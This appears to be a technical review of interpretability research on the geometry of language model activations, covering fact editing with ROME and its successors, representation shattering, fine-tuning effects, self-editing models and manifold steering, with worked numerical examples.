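For example, suppose W is the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 1), v\* = (1, 3) and C = [4, 0; 0, 1], so that ordinary keys are larger along the first coordinate. The update adds [0, 0; 0.4, 1.6] to W, which then maps k\* to v\*. The output for the key (1, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4). Without the weighting by C, it would have changed to (1, 1). The weighting makes outputs change less for common keys and more for rare ones, but the update still alters the output for every key that isn't orthogonal to C⁻¹k\*.

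On a standard test with 10,000 facts, a model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact, used ROME to overwrite it at each of nine layers, and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

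Researchers usually edit layers 4 to 9 of this model, and these edits worked even though tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

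These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96 percent of the maximum in every layer except the last, which leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But ROME's success across layers also undermines the idea that an edit must reach the place where the fact is stored. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edited layer could add a vector that outweighs what the other layers contribute about the old answer. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task that resembles tracing more closely, in which the edit must restore the correct answer despite noise in the subject. On that task, tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

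Editing methods did worse in later tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that single edits succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on realistic question answering, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports. The gap arose mainly because earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token while scoring it, which revealed both the content and the length of the answer. Some researchers have since moved to other ways of updating a model, such as retrieving documents at run time or fine-tuning on synthetic documents that state the new fact. Others still locate a component and train only that part. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues mention several such methods and repeat the caution from Hase and colleagues that the best place to edit may be somewhere other than the located component.

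### One edit to a ring of 2,048 entities

High scores on the edited fact don't measure the edit's effect on the surrounding structure. To study that effect, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small model on facts whose structure they had designed. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three rings, each containing all of them in an independent random order. Each ring has eight relations, which link an entity to those one, two, three or four steps away in either direction. Each training text is a random walk through these facts: an entity, a relation such as "two steps clockwise in ring I", the entity found there, another relation, and so on.

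A two-layer transformer with activations of only 24 numbers learned to predict these texts. It recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts, depending on the ring. It was about as accurate on facts it had seen only in reverse, and it correctly answered 79 to 94 percent of questions that combined two relations in a way it hadn't seen. Its activations also formed a ring in the correct order. Nishi and colleagues showed this with Isomap, a method that links each point to its nearest neighbors and draws a map that preserves distances along those links. Isomap suits curved shapes better than PCA, which can flatten them.

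They then edited single facts with ROME. Suppose entities 1 to 5 follow each other clockwise on a ring. An edit could change the fact "one step clockwise from 1 is 2" to "one step clockwise from 1 is 5". This edit has a distance of 3, because 5 is three steps clockwise from 2. The new fact contradicts others that the model still holds, including the fact that 5 is four steps clockwise from 1.

To measure the damage, Nishi and colleagues computed the distances between all pairs of entities in activation space before and after the edit. Their distortion score is

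R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖,

where D is the table of distances and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have distances of 1, 1 and 2. If the last point moves to 3, the distances become 1, 2 and 3, and R is √2/√6, or 0.58. Rotating or shifting the entire shape leaves R at 0. Doubling its size gives an R of 1, although the shape is the same, so the score mixes distortion with growth.

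For edits to facts that the model had learned correctly, R averaged 1.80 at distance 1, 21.93 at distance 2, 26.22 at distance 3 and 27.90 at distance 4. These values are probably percentages, because as ratios the larger ones would mean that the distances had grown at least twentyfold overall. Either way, the distortion rises about twelvefold between distances 1 and 2 and only slightly after that. Accuracy on facts from the edited ring followed the same pattern, falling by 1.5, 67.0, 77.1 and 77.9 percentage points. It fell by almost as much in the other two rings, even though ROME had used one of them as knowledge to preserve. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering.

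Even when ROME corrected a fact that the model had learned wrongly, recall fell by about 22 points on average. The edits that distorted the distances most also reduced accuracy most, with an r² of 0.905. The published plots of broken rings are weaker evidence than these numbers, because Nishi and colleagues used the model's own answers to choose which entities to plot, and R doesn't depend on that choice.

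They argue that the broken geometry explains the lost accuracy, but acknowledge that they haven't formally proved it. Every fact passes through the edited matrix, so damage to it could instead distort the ring and lower accuracy without the distortion causing the errors. One could test this by patching the original ring coordinates back into the edited model and checking whether its answers recover.

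### The months in Llama, and cities in GPT-2

Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the months form a ring at layer 19. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. For example, they changed the answer to "January is followed eight months later by the month of" from September to August, July or June. Each distance from the correct answer required 36 edits, one for each of the twelve starting months at offsets of eight, nine and ten months. They applied these edits in successive batches of four.

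As the edit distance grew from 1 to 3, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning benchmark, gradually declined. The distortion grew in the same way in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer. The new facts did not require this distortion, since at distance 1 a model could satisfy all 36 edits by treating "eight" as seven, "nine" as eight and "ten" as nine, and leaving the months where they were. The distortion therefore comes from the way MEMIT inserts the facts.

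Evidence from shapes other than rings is weaker. Nishi and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place each of 25 European cities in a different country, once in the country closest to the original in activation space and once in the farthest. Edits to the farthest country caused 1.15 times as much distortion on average. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the effect is small, and the countries and cities didn't form a recognizable tree even before the edits.

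### Many edits, and attempts to protect the rest

Damage in real language models shows up most consistently after many edits, which is why Nishi and colleagues used batches for Llama. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that the methods they tested broke down after 1,000 sequential edits. Each rank-one change may be tolerable on its own, but the next edit starts from a matrix whose outputs have already changed slightly.

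AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to prevent this build-up. It collects the keys of knowledge to be preserved in a matrix K₀ and finds a projection P such that PK₀ = 0. It then adds a change of the form ΔP to the weights, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, protecting the key (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate free. Adding [0, 0; 0, 2] to the identity matrix still sends (1, 1) to (1, 3), and the output for (1, 0) doesn't change. But if we also protect (0, 1), no direction is left free, so no edit is possible. A real model has far more keys than dimensions, so AlphaEdit has to treat directions in which the protected keys barely vary as free, which makes its protection only approximate.

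Nishi and colleagues tested AlphaEdit in their ring experiments, along with MEMIT and PMET, another method from the same family. The table gives the average distortion score R and the change in recall, in percentage points, for facts in the edited ring.

| Method | R at distance 2 | R at distance 3 | R at distance 4 | Change in recall at distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.93 | 26.22 | 27.90 | −77.9 |
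| MEMIT | 8.58 | 9.32 | 8.78 | −68.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.77 | 8.44 | 7.68 | −63.5 |
| PMET | 6.55 | 6.44 | 6.41 | −54.7 |

The newer methods cause about a third as much distortion as ROME or less, but they still destroy most of the model's knowledge of the ring. Nishi and colleagues say that distortion grows with edit distance for all four methods. For the newer three, however, it hardly changes after distance 2, so it depends mostly on whether the new answer is an immediate neighbor of the old one. Accuracy also doesn't closely track R, since MEMIT causes less than a third of ROME's distortion but preserves only nine more points of recall. The model may be unusually fragile because it has to represent 2,048 entities with 24-dimensional activations.

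### Does fine-tuning build new structure?

Fine-tuning changes many matrices using many examples. Wang and colleagues distinguish rewriting, which moves a subspace, from reweighting, which changes how the model uses it. They compared two common kinds of fine-tuning in Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They used each method to increase or decrease two behaviors, getting stuck in repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe).

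For each behavior, they first used a classifier to select a small set of feed-forward units whose activity predicts it, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then ran PCA on the activity of these units to get a subspace for the original model and one for each trained model. They measured the overlap between subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. For example, two lines 25 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.82.

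The average overlap with the original subspace was 0.745 after SFT (an average angle of 25 degrees) and 0.939 after DPO (7.6 degrees). Running DPO after SFT didn't restore the original subspace, and overlaps stayed between 0.60 and 0.72. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behavior, while training on rewards mostly reweights it.

But the DPO runs also changed behavior much less than the SFT runs. On one of the two measures of sycophancy, the model scored 0.370 after DPO meant to increase the behavior and 0.342 after DPO meant to decrease it. The corresponding scores after SFT were 0.886 and 0.442. A subspace may have stayed in place under DPO because the training had little effect. A fair comparison would match the runs by how far they changed the behavior. The controlled experiments also cover only one model and only DPO, which is one of several methods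 that train on preferences or rewards.

The methods group differently under a broader measurement. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked the effective rank of activations, which is related to the entropy of the variance. Early in pretraining, the activations collapsed into a few directions. They then spread over many, and later contracted again along the weaker ones while performance on tasks improved. After pretraining, SFT and DPO spread the variance further, while reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check concentrated it.

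This result groups DPO with SFT, whereas Wang and colleagues separate them. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The whole cloud of representations can spread into new directions while a subspace of a few dimensions within it does not change. The claim that fine-tuning preserves the geometry is therefore too vague to be true or false until someone specifies which part of the geometry they mean and how they measured it.

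### Sharpening what is already there

Experiments on narrow tasks show more closely how fine-tuning changes a particular shape. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a guessing game with made-up words such as "baf" and "teq". For each word, the model answers "left" or "right" and sees a reward. Then all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that infers a hidden rule can reverse every answer after one mistake, while a model that learns each word separately has to relearn them all. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy right after that first mistake was clearly above chance.

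They called the geometry abstract if it represented the hidden rule in the same way for every word. The parallelism score compares the arrows from each word's activation under one rule to its activation under the other. If "baf" moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and "teq" moves from (3, 0) to (3, 1), both arrows are (0, 1) and the score is 1. If "teq" moved to (4, 0) instead, the arrows would be at right angles and the score would be 0. A second measure trains a linear classifier to recognize the rule in some conditions and tests it in others, where chance accuracy is 0.5.

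Open models from the Llama and Qwen families showed inference in 16.2 percent of sessions before fine-tuning and in 76.1 percent after fine-tuning on text from other games of the same kind. Averaged over layers, the parallelism score for the hidden rule rose from 0.481 to 0.638, and accuracy across conditions rose from 0.591 to 0.666. These increases were larger in middle and higher layers.

Before fine-tuning, an ordinary linear classifier could already identify the rule with an accuracy of 0.750, which rose to 0.869 afterward. Fine-tuning therefore made existing information more regular and easier to apply to a new word. These scores don't measure whether the direction that carries the rule also rotated, but the overlap measure of Wang and colleagues would detect that.

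Todd and colleagues found a similar sharpening in calendar arithmetic. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. Earlier work had found that the model solves these by ordinary addition, treating June as 6, and represents the numbers on several circles, including ones with periods 2, 5 and 10. On the period-10 circle, for example, 3, 13 and 23 share one point. The arithmetic uses these number circles, which are distinct from the calendar ring in a PCA plot of the months.

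The original model answered 36.3 percent of the questions correctly. After LoRA fine-tuning on questions where the month number and the offset add up to at most 24, it answered 71.9 percent correctly. The activations also fitted the ideal circles better. R² rose by 0.23 on average for the periods tied to base 10, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. Fine-tuning strengthened the circles the model already used and added no obvious new ones.

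### Training toward a chosen shape

If better answers come with cleaner circles, one could try to train the circles directly. Todd and colleagues did this for both numbers in the question, the month and the offset. For a number v and a period T, the target on an ideal circle is

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T)),

rotated and scaled to match the circle that the model already has. The loss is the squared distance between this target and the average activation for v, plus a term that controls how widely individual activations scatter around the average. The model never received the correct answers. Its accuracy still rose to 73.3 percent, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

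In a second task, the model had to break lines of text at a fixed width. In layer 5, it represents the number of characters since the last line break along a helix, a spring-shaped coil. The table gives the average error in characters and the share of variance that an ideal helix explains.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Error | Fit to the helix |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned on correct line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
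| Trained only toward the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the shape helped, but the resulting model made larger errors than the model trained on correct answers, even though its helix was much cleaner. The task evidently requires more than a clean shape.

In a patching experiment, Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened circle coordinates from a fine-tuned model into the original one, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy on the months task rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. Copying the helix reduced the line-breaking error only from 13.5 to 12.9. They recovered most of the gain on the months task by instead copying the coordinates along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training toward a circle must therefore also change other parts of the activations, and the improvement depends on those changes. The same caution applies to representation shattering, because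 a shape and a behavior can improve or deteriorate together even when repairing the shape alone would do little.

Zeng and Wang also trained the model on geometry alone in their guessing game, using a loss that pushed the arrows between rules, responses and rewards to be parallel across conditions. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent after fine-tuning on game text. Applying the loss to the higher layers raised accuracy by 0.206, while applying it to the lower layers raised it by 0.048, which wasn't statistically significant. This supports a causal role for the geometry of the higher layers, though, as before, training on geometry can also change other things in the model. The loss also depends on labels for the hidden rule, so the model received information about the task.

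Both experiments start from a structure researchers had already identified. Pan and Woodard (2026), in *GeoLAN*, instead tried to improve the overall distribution of activations, without targeting particular concepts. Activations often crowd into a narrow cone, which may make concepts harder to tell apart. One of their two loss terms rescales activations to length 1, projects them onto random directions and penalizes any departure from a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Points spread evenly around a circle, for example, have a variance of 1/2 in every direction. The other term discourages attention heads from concentrating on very few tokens.

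The activations became less concentrated in a cone in Llama 3 8B, as intended, but more concentrated in Gemma 3 1B. Pan and Woodard suggest that small models have to pack concepts into shared directions rather than spread them out. That is plausible, but they compared only a few models, each with four random seeds. The control runs also used weight decay, which affects how features share space, and the GeoLAN runs didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss terms. Even a successful result would show only that the cloud had become rounder, not that the months or any other concept had a more useful arrangement inside it.

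### Models that write their own training data

In all these cases, people chose the data or the target. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives part of that choice to the model, using a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", new training text such as a list of the passage's implications. An inner update fine-tunes the model on this text with LoRA, and the model then has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

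An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. For each passage, the model writes several self-edits, and the software uses each one to teach the passage's content to a copy of the model. The accuracy of the updated copy is the reward. The software then fine-tunes the model further on the self-edits that led to the best results.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension data set. The model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly without any update and 33.5 percent after fine-tuning on the passage itself. Adding the model's own notes to the training data raised this to 39.7 percent before the outer loop and 47.0 percent after two rounds. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3 percent. They also tested a small, simplified set of visual puzzles, where the self-edit chooses ways to expand the examples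 and settings such as the learning rate. The outer loop raised the success rate on these puzzles from 20 percent to 72.5 percent.

The updates interfere with each other. As a model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. This resembles the damage from many edits in sequence, but the resemblance may be superficial because Zweiger and colleagues measured accuracy, not the shape of the activations. SEAL's inner update is a form of supervised fine-tuning, the method that moved subspaces most in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, so self-edits might move them too. Measuring the overlap before and after a series of self-edits would be a simple test.

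SEAL does change the map, and the model writes the text that determines how. It is still a weak example of self-directed change. The researchers chose the passages, the reward and the algorithm that turns text into new weights, and the software ran the updates. The outer loop selects notes that raise a test score, and the model can write such notes without having any aim for its own weights, let alone its geometry.

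### Layers that update as they read

Some designs build weight updates into the model's ordinary operation. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), Sun, Li and colleagues replaced attention with a layer that contains a small network of its own and trains it on each token as it arrives. In the simplest version this network is a matrix W. For each token the layer computes a key k and a value v, then takes a gradient step that brings Wk closer to v:

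Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η(Wₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ,

where η is the step size. Starting from a matrix of zeros, with η = 1, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2), one step gives [0, 0; 2, 0], which returns (0, 2) when it receives the same key again. Like ROME, the layer stores a value under a key by adding a rank-one matrix, but it does so at every token and without anyone choosing a fact. If every step instead used the gradient at the zero matrix, the result would be η times the sum of vₜkₜᵀ, the matrix behind linear attention.

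*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024) develops the idea with a deeper inner network. Its updates are larger for tokens the network predicted badly, and a learned forgetting rate keeps old material from filling the network.

Whether this counts as a change of map depends on what we count as weights. The inner matrix changes during a text, so the map for that layer alone changes. But after ordinary training, the initial matrix, the step size and the functions that compute keys and values are fixed, and together they determine the inner matrix from the text so far. If the software resets the matrix for each new text, the whole model is still a fixed function from texts to activations, and these updates are a change of context. If the software keeps the matrix for the next conversation, the earlier text has a lasting effect, as a weight edit would.

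Sun, Li and colleagues evaluated their layers mainly on text prediction, and did not track how feature manifolds change as the inner matrix changes. The model also controls less of the update than it does in SEAL. Designers choose the form of the update and its objective, and ordinary training sets the rest. The text then determines each step automatically, and the model never selects what to store in pursuit of a goal.

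## What steering reveals about curves in activation space

A curve fitted to activations may be something the model uses, or it may only describe where a few points lie. Steering can help tell which, because a researcher can move an activation onto the curve or off it and observe the output. On the ring of weekdays with radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the center, where no day lies, while the route along the ring passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

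Linear steering takes the straight route. To move from an activation a to an activation b, it uses the points

h(t) = (1 − t)a + tb,

with t running from 0 to 1. Manifold steering first fits a curve through known activations and gives each point on it a coordinate, such as an angle. It then changes that coordinate steadily, so the activation stays on the curve.

A made-up example shows why steering from Monday to Thursday along the ring can give different results from steering along a straight line. Suppose the later layers score each day by five times the dot product of the activation with that day's position on the ring. All non-day words together get a fixed score of 3, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Halfway along the ring route, Tuesday and Wednesday get 44 percent each and non-day words get 10 percent. Halfway along the straight line, Tuesday and Wednesday get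 only 9 percent each and non-day words get 68 percent, because every dot product shrinks near the center of the ring.

This readout only compares the activation with seven points, so it would work equally well if the ring had nothing between them. Better results from steering along a curve are therefore evidence that the arrangement of the points matters, but not that the model uses the curve itself.

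### A curve in the activations and a curve in the outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared the two routes in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and averaged the ones that shared a correct answer to get one point per day. They fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the seven points.

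They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. To measure the distance between two such lists, p and q, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

where √p is the list of square roots. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, (0.64, 0.36) and (0.36, 0.64) have the square roots (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so their distance is 0.2. The average outputs for the seven answers also form a ring in calendar order, because the model gives some probability to the days next to the correct one.

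Wurgaft and colleagues repeated this with the months of the year, the letters of the alphabet and ages from 10 to 100. Letters and ages have a first and a last value, so their curves are open. For each task, the researchers compared distances along the activation curve with those along the output curve, then ran two kinds of intervention.

In the first, they chose pairs of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, and replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line between them. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between nonadjacent days, and near the midpoint other tokens sometimes received more probability than any day. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the research company behind the study, shows a case in which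 the predicted tokens are no longer days.

Each route's score was the sum, along the route, of the distance −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) between each output p and the nearest point q on the output curve. A low score means that the outputs resemble those the model produces without intervention.

The second intervention ran in reverse. It took a path along the output curve and used an optimizer to search for activations that would produce those outputs. The optimizer started with a straight line between two average activations, and the line bent toward the activation curve. An R² of 1 would mean that the resulting path lay exactly on the activation curve.

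| Task | Correlation with distances along the output curve (activation curve / straight line) | Departure from natural outputs (manifold / linear steering) | R² with the activation curve (optimized path / straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
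| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The curve does better than the straight line on every measure, but the size of its advantage is hard to interpret because distances along any two curves tend to correlate if the curves pass through the same points in the same order. For example, if four points are separated by steps of 1, 2 and 1 on one curve and 2, 1 and 1 on another, the six pairwise distances still have a correlation of 0.80. This partly explains the near-perfect correlations for letters and ages.

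The two steering methods also differ in more than the path they follow. Linear steering replaced the entire activation with a point on the line between two averages, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's original activation. Some of linear steering's poor results could therefore come from the information it erased. A fairer test would move along the straight line within the same 64 dimensions.

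The spline passes through the average activation of every intermediate day by construction, so it should produce normal outputs there. A path of straight segments from each day to the next would do the same. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, this path would never be more than 0.10 from the circle. Comparing the two paths would test whether the bend between neighboring days matters, or only the order of the days.

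In principle, the reverse search is stronger evidence, because its target came from the outputs alone. But Wurgaft and colleagues confined it to 32 principal components of natural activations, which keeps the result in a region where those activations vary. For months, letters and ages, they also penalized activations of unusual length to avoid what they call a "high-norm shortcut". The weekday search had no such penalty, and its result still bent toward the ring.

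### Other curves, and curves without labels

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. The network's activations form a curve as the car's position changes. Decoding points along this curve produced frames of the car moving smoothly uphill, while decoding points along a straight line produced blurred frames in which the car's position was ambiguous.

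They report a correlation of 0.996 between distances along the activation curve and the output curve for this network, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. However, they calculated the "output" probability of each position from how close the activation was to the average activation for that position. The high correlation therefore follows largely from how they defined the output, and the decoded frames are better evidence.

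The method extends to surfaces. When a prompt had arranged words in a grid, moving along one coordinate of a fitted surface changed the predicted grid position along one axis but barely changed it along the other.

All these experiments involve concepts with a known order, and in most of them the model outputs the concept directly, such as a day. It is harder to say what curve, if any, would represent refusal or sycophancy, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave such concepts to future work. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) addresses the need for labels by using an autoencoder to recover the activation manifold from the data. It still evaluates the results against the same kind of output curve, a spline through average outputs.

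### Beliefs about a list of numbers

The mean of a distribution can vary continuously, unlike the days of the week, which have no standard values between them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers, such as "533,460,689,432", drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). This model has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a histogram of possible next numbers. After about 100 numbers, the histogram closely matched the distribution the numbers came from. Sarfati and colleagues describe the model as having a belief, or posterior, about the distribution's mean and standard deviation.

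Activations for means from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, formed a smooth, strongly bent curve. So did activations for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with a mean of 500. A linear probe trained to tell apart two nearby means became less accurate on more distant ones, so the model doesn't represent the mean along a single direction over the whole range. But blending the probes for neighboring means approximated the probe for a mean between them well, which suggests that intermediate values lie in order along the curve.

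The two curves don't determine the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation. When Sarfati and colleagues added the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation, the sums didn't match the actual average activations. Modell describes an activation as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. Under that description, the mean and standard deviation would have to count as one two-dimensional concept.

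To see how these activations move with evidence, the researchers drew 1,000 numbers from a distribution with mean 300, then more from a distribution with mean 700. The mean of the model's output moved quickly to 700. The output's standard deviation first grew, then took about 300 tokens to return to its true value.

An ideal observer who assumed that the distribution never changed would adapt much more slowly, because it would give all the numbers equal weight. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, its estimate of the mean would be

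(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 = 392,

with a standard deviation of about 196. When the numbers switched back and forth repeatedly, the model adapted faster to later switches than to early ones. Its weights stayed fixed, so this is a change of context.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to directly produce a belief with a mean of 500, keeping the standard deviation at 100. They took the average final-layer activations for means of 300 and 700 and added half the difference between them to activations for 300. The output distribution reached the target mean but was far too wide. Moving along a curve fitted through the average activations kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. Gradually changing the steering direction by blending probes also preserved the standard deviation, but only between means of about 300 and 500.

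Steering along a straight line could have worked in principle. Under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log probability of a number x is −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging this for means of 300 and 700 gives −(x − 500)²/2σ² plus a constant, which is the log probability for the intended mean of 500 with the same standard deviation. The step from a final-layer activation to the token scores is linear apart from normalization. The extra width must therefore come from the normalization, or from scores that don't follow the ideal formula.

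The model also produced a wide output after the switch from 300 to 700. Linear steering missed the intended family of distributions, but the resulting activations might resemble some that occur while the model adapts to new evidence. Comparing the two sets of activations directly would show whether they do.

### Rotating one curve against another

Better evidence that a model uses a curve comes from a task that requires comparing two quantities. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the earlier lines were and whether the next word will fit.

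Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so its accuracy did not indicate that the representation was curved.

The researchers tested the curve by intervening on the model's activations. Removing the curve's six-dimensional subspace from an early layer harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. They also took a text whose current line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another. The probability of a line break changed to match the new count, even when they changed the activation only within those six dimensions.

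One kind of attention head compares the current character count with the line width. The query carries the count, and the key at an earlier line break carries the width of the line that ended there. The head's matrices rotate the count and width curves relative to each other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width.

In a simplified two-dimensional version, each count or width c sits on a circle at an angle of 2c degrees. If the head rotates the query forward by 10 degrees, the dot product for count i and width w is

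cos(2(w − i − 5)°),

which is largest when five characters remain. With a width of 50, the dot product is 0.64 at count 20 and reaches 1 at count 45. With a width of 80, the same head responds most at count 75, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each width. If counts and widths lay on straight lines, the corresponding dot product would be a multiple of i × w. That product keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

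The real curves have more dimensions but behave similarly. In the residual stream, the cosine between the directions for counts and widths is at most about 0.25. After the head applies its matrices, the cosine is almost 1 for counts slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full.

One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model distinguishes these cases by adding the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from average activations separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of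 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is computation on existing geometry, despite the word "manipulate" in the title. Training fixed the head's matrices, and the head applies the same rotation to every text. The rotated vectors exist only inside the head, while the original ones stay in the residual stream for later layers to use. As a line gets longer, successive tokens receive activations farther along the curve of counts, but the curve doesn't change. It also stays the same when certain character sequences disrupt the count because the attention heads involved attend to those sequences instead. Gurnee and colleagues compare this effect to a visual illusion.

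The character curve is also more plausibly continuous than the weekday ring. Every whole number of characters occurs in ordinary text, and the probes' typical error is about five characters, so neighboring counts are too close together for the model to separate cleanly.

### Steps between the days

The weekday ring has much larger gaps. Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary text produces seven clusters of activations, with little between them once the shift common to all seven days is removed. They also tested the effect of steering activations into the gaps.

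They fitted the ring as Wurgaft and colleagues did, but steered much earlier, at layer 2, and at the weekday itself in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As the activation moved around the ring at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. This step-like pattern became more pronounced from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 instead gave a smoother response.

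To measure this more directly, they computed how much a tiny change to the layer-2 activation altered the layer-28 activation at the end of the sentence. The effect was smallest at the seven days. The areas of low sensitivity extended inward and outward from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows the ratio of each model's sensitivity between the days to its sensitivity at the days.

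| Model | For changes along the ring | For changes in all directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large in Llama and Mistral, but mainly for movement along the ring. In GPT-2 XL, it is small even along the ring. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday tokens from Llama's output, the overall response shrank but still had seven peaks, so the steps don't arise only because the vocabulary has seven separate names for the days.

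Earlier studies found that natural activations often lie in regions where small changes have little effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore take the seven minima as a sign of seven discrete states, though they concede that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

A continuous ring could also produce steps if later layers sharpened small differences. In the made-up readout from the start of this section, a point a quarter of the way along the ring from Monday to Tuesday gives Monday 72 percent of the two days' combined probability. Multiplying the dot products by 20 instead of 5 raises Monday's share to 98 percent without moving the point. The sensitivity results therefore show how later layers treat points between the days. The clusters in ordinary text are better evidence that the model rarely uses those points.

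Doubt between two days moves activations toward the center of the ring, by 21 to 27 percent when a prompt gives both days equal weight, so it doesn't fill the gaps between days either. Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in Llama 3.1 70B. Questions with larger offsets made the model less certain of the answer, and the weekday averages for different ranges of offsets formed separate circles, stacked roughly like a bent cylinder. In both cases, confidence varied across the ring rather than along it.

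The weekday results of Wurgaft and colleagues still show that the days lie in calendar order, and that moving through them in that order gives more coherent outputs than cutting across the middle. But smooth behavior at layer 28 doesn't show that the points between days are meaningful, because only a few layers remain to turn the activation into an output.

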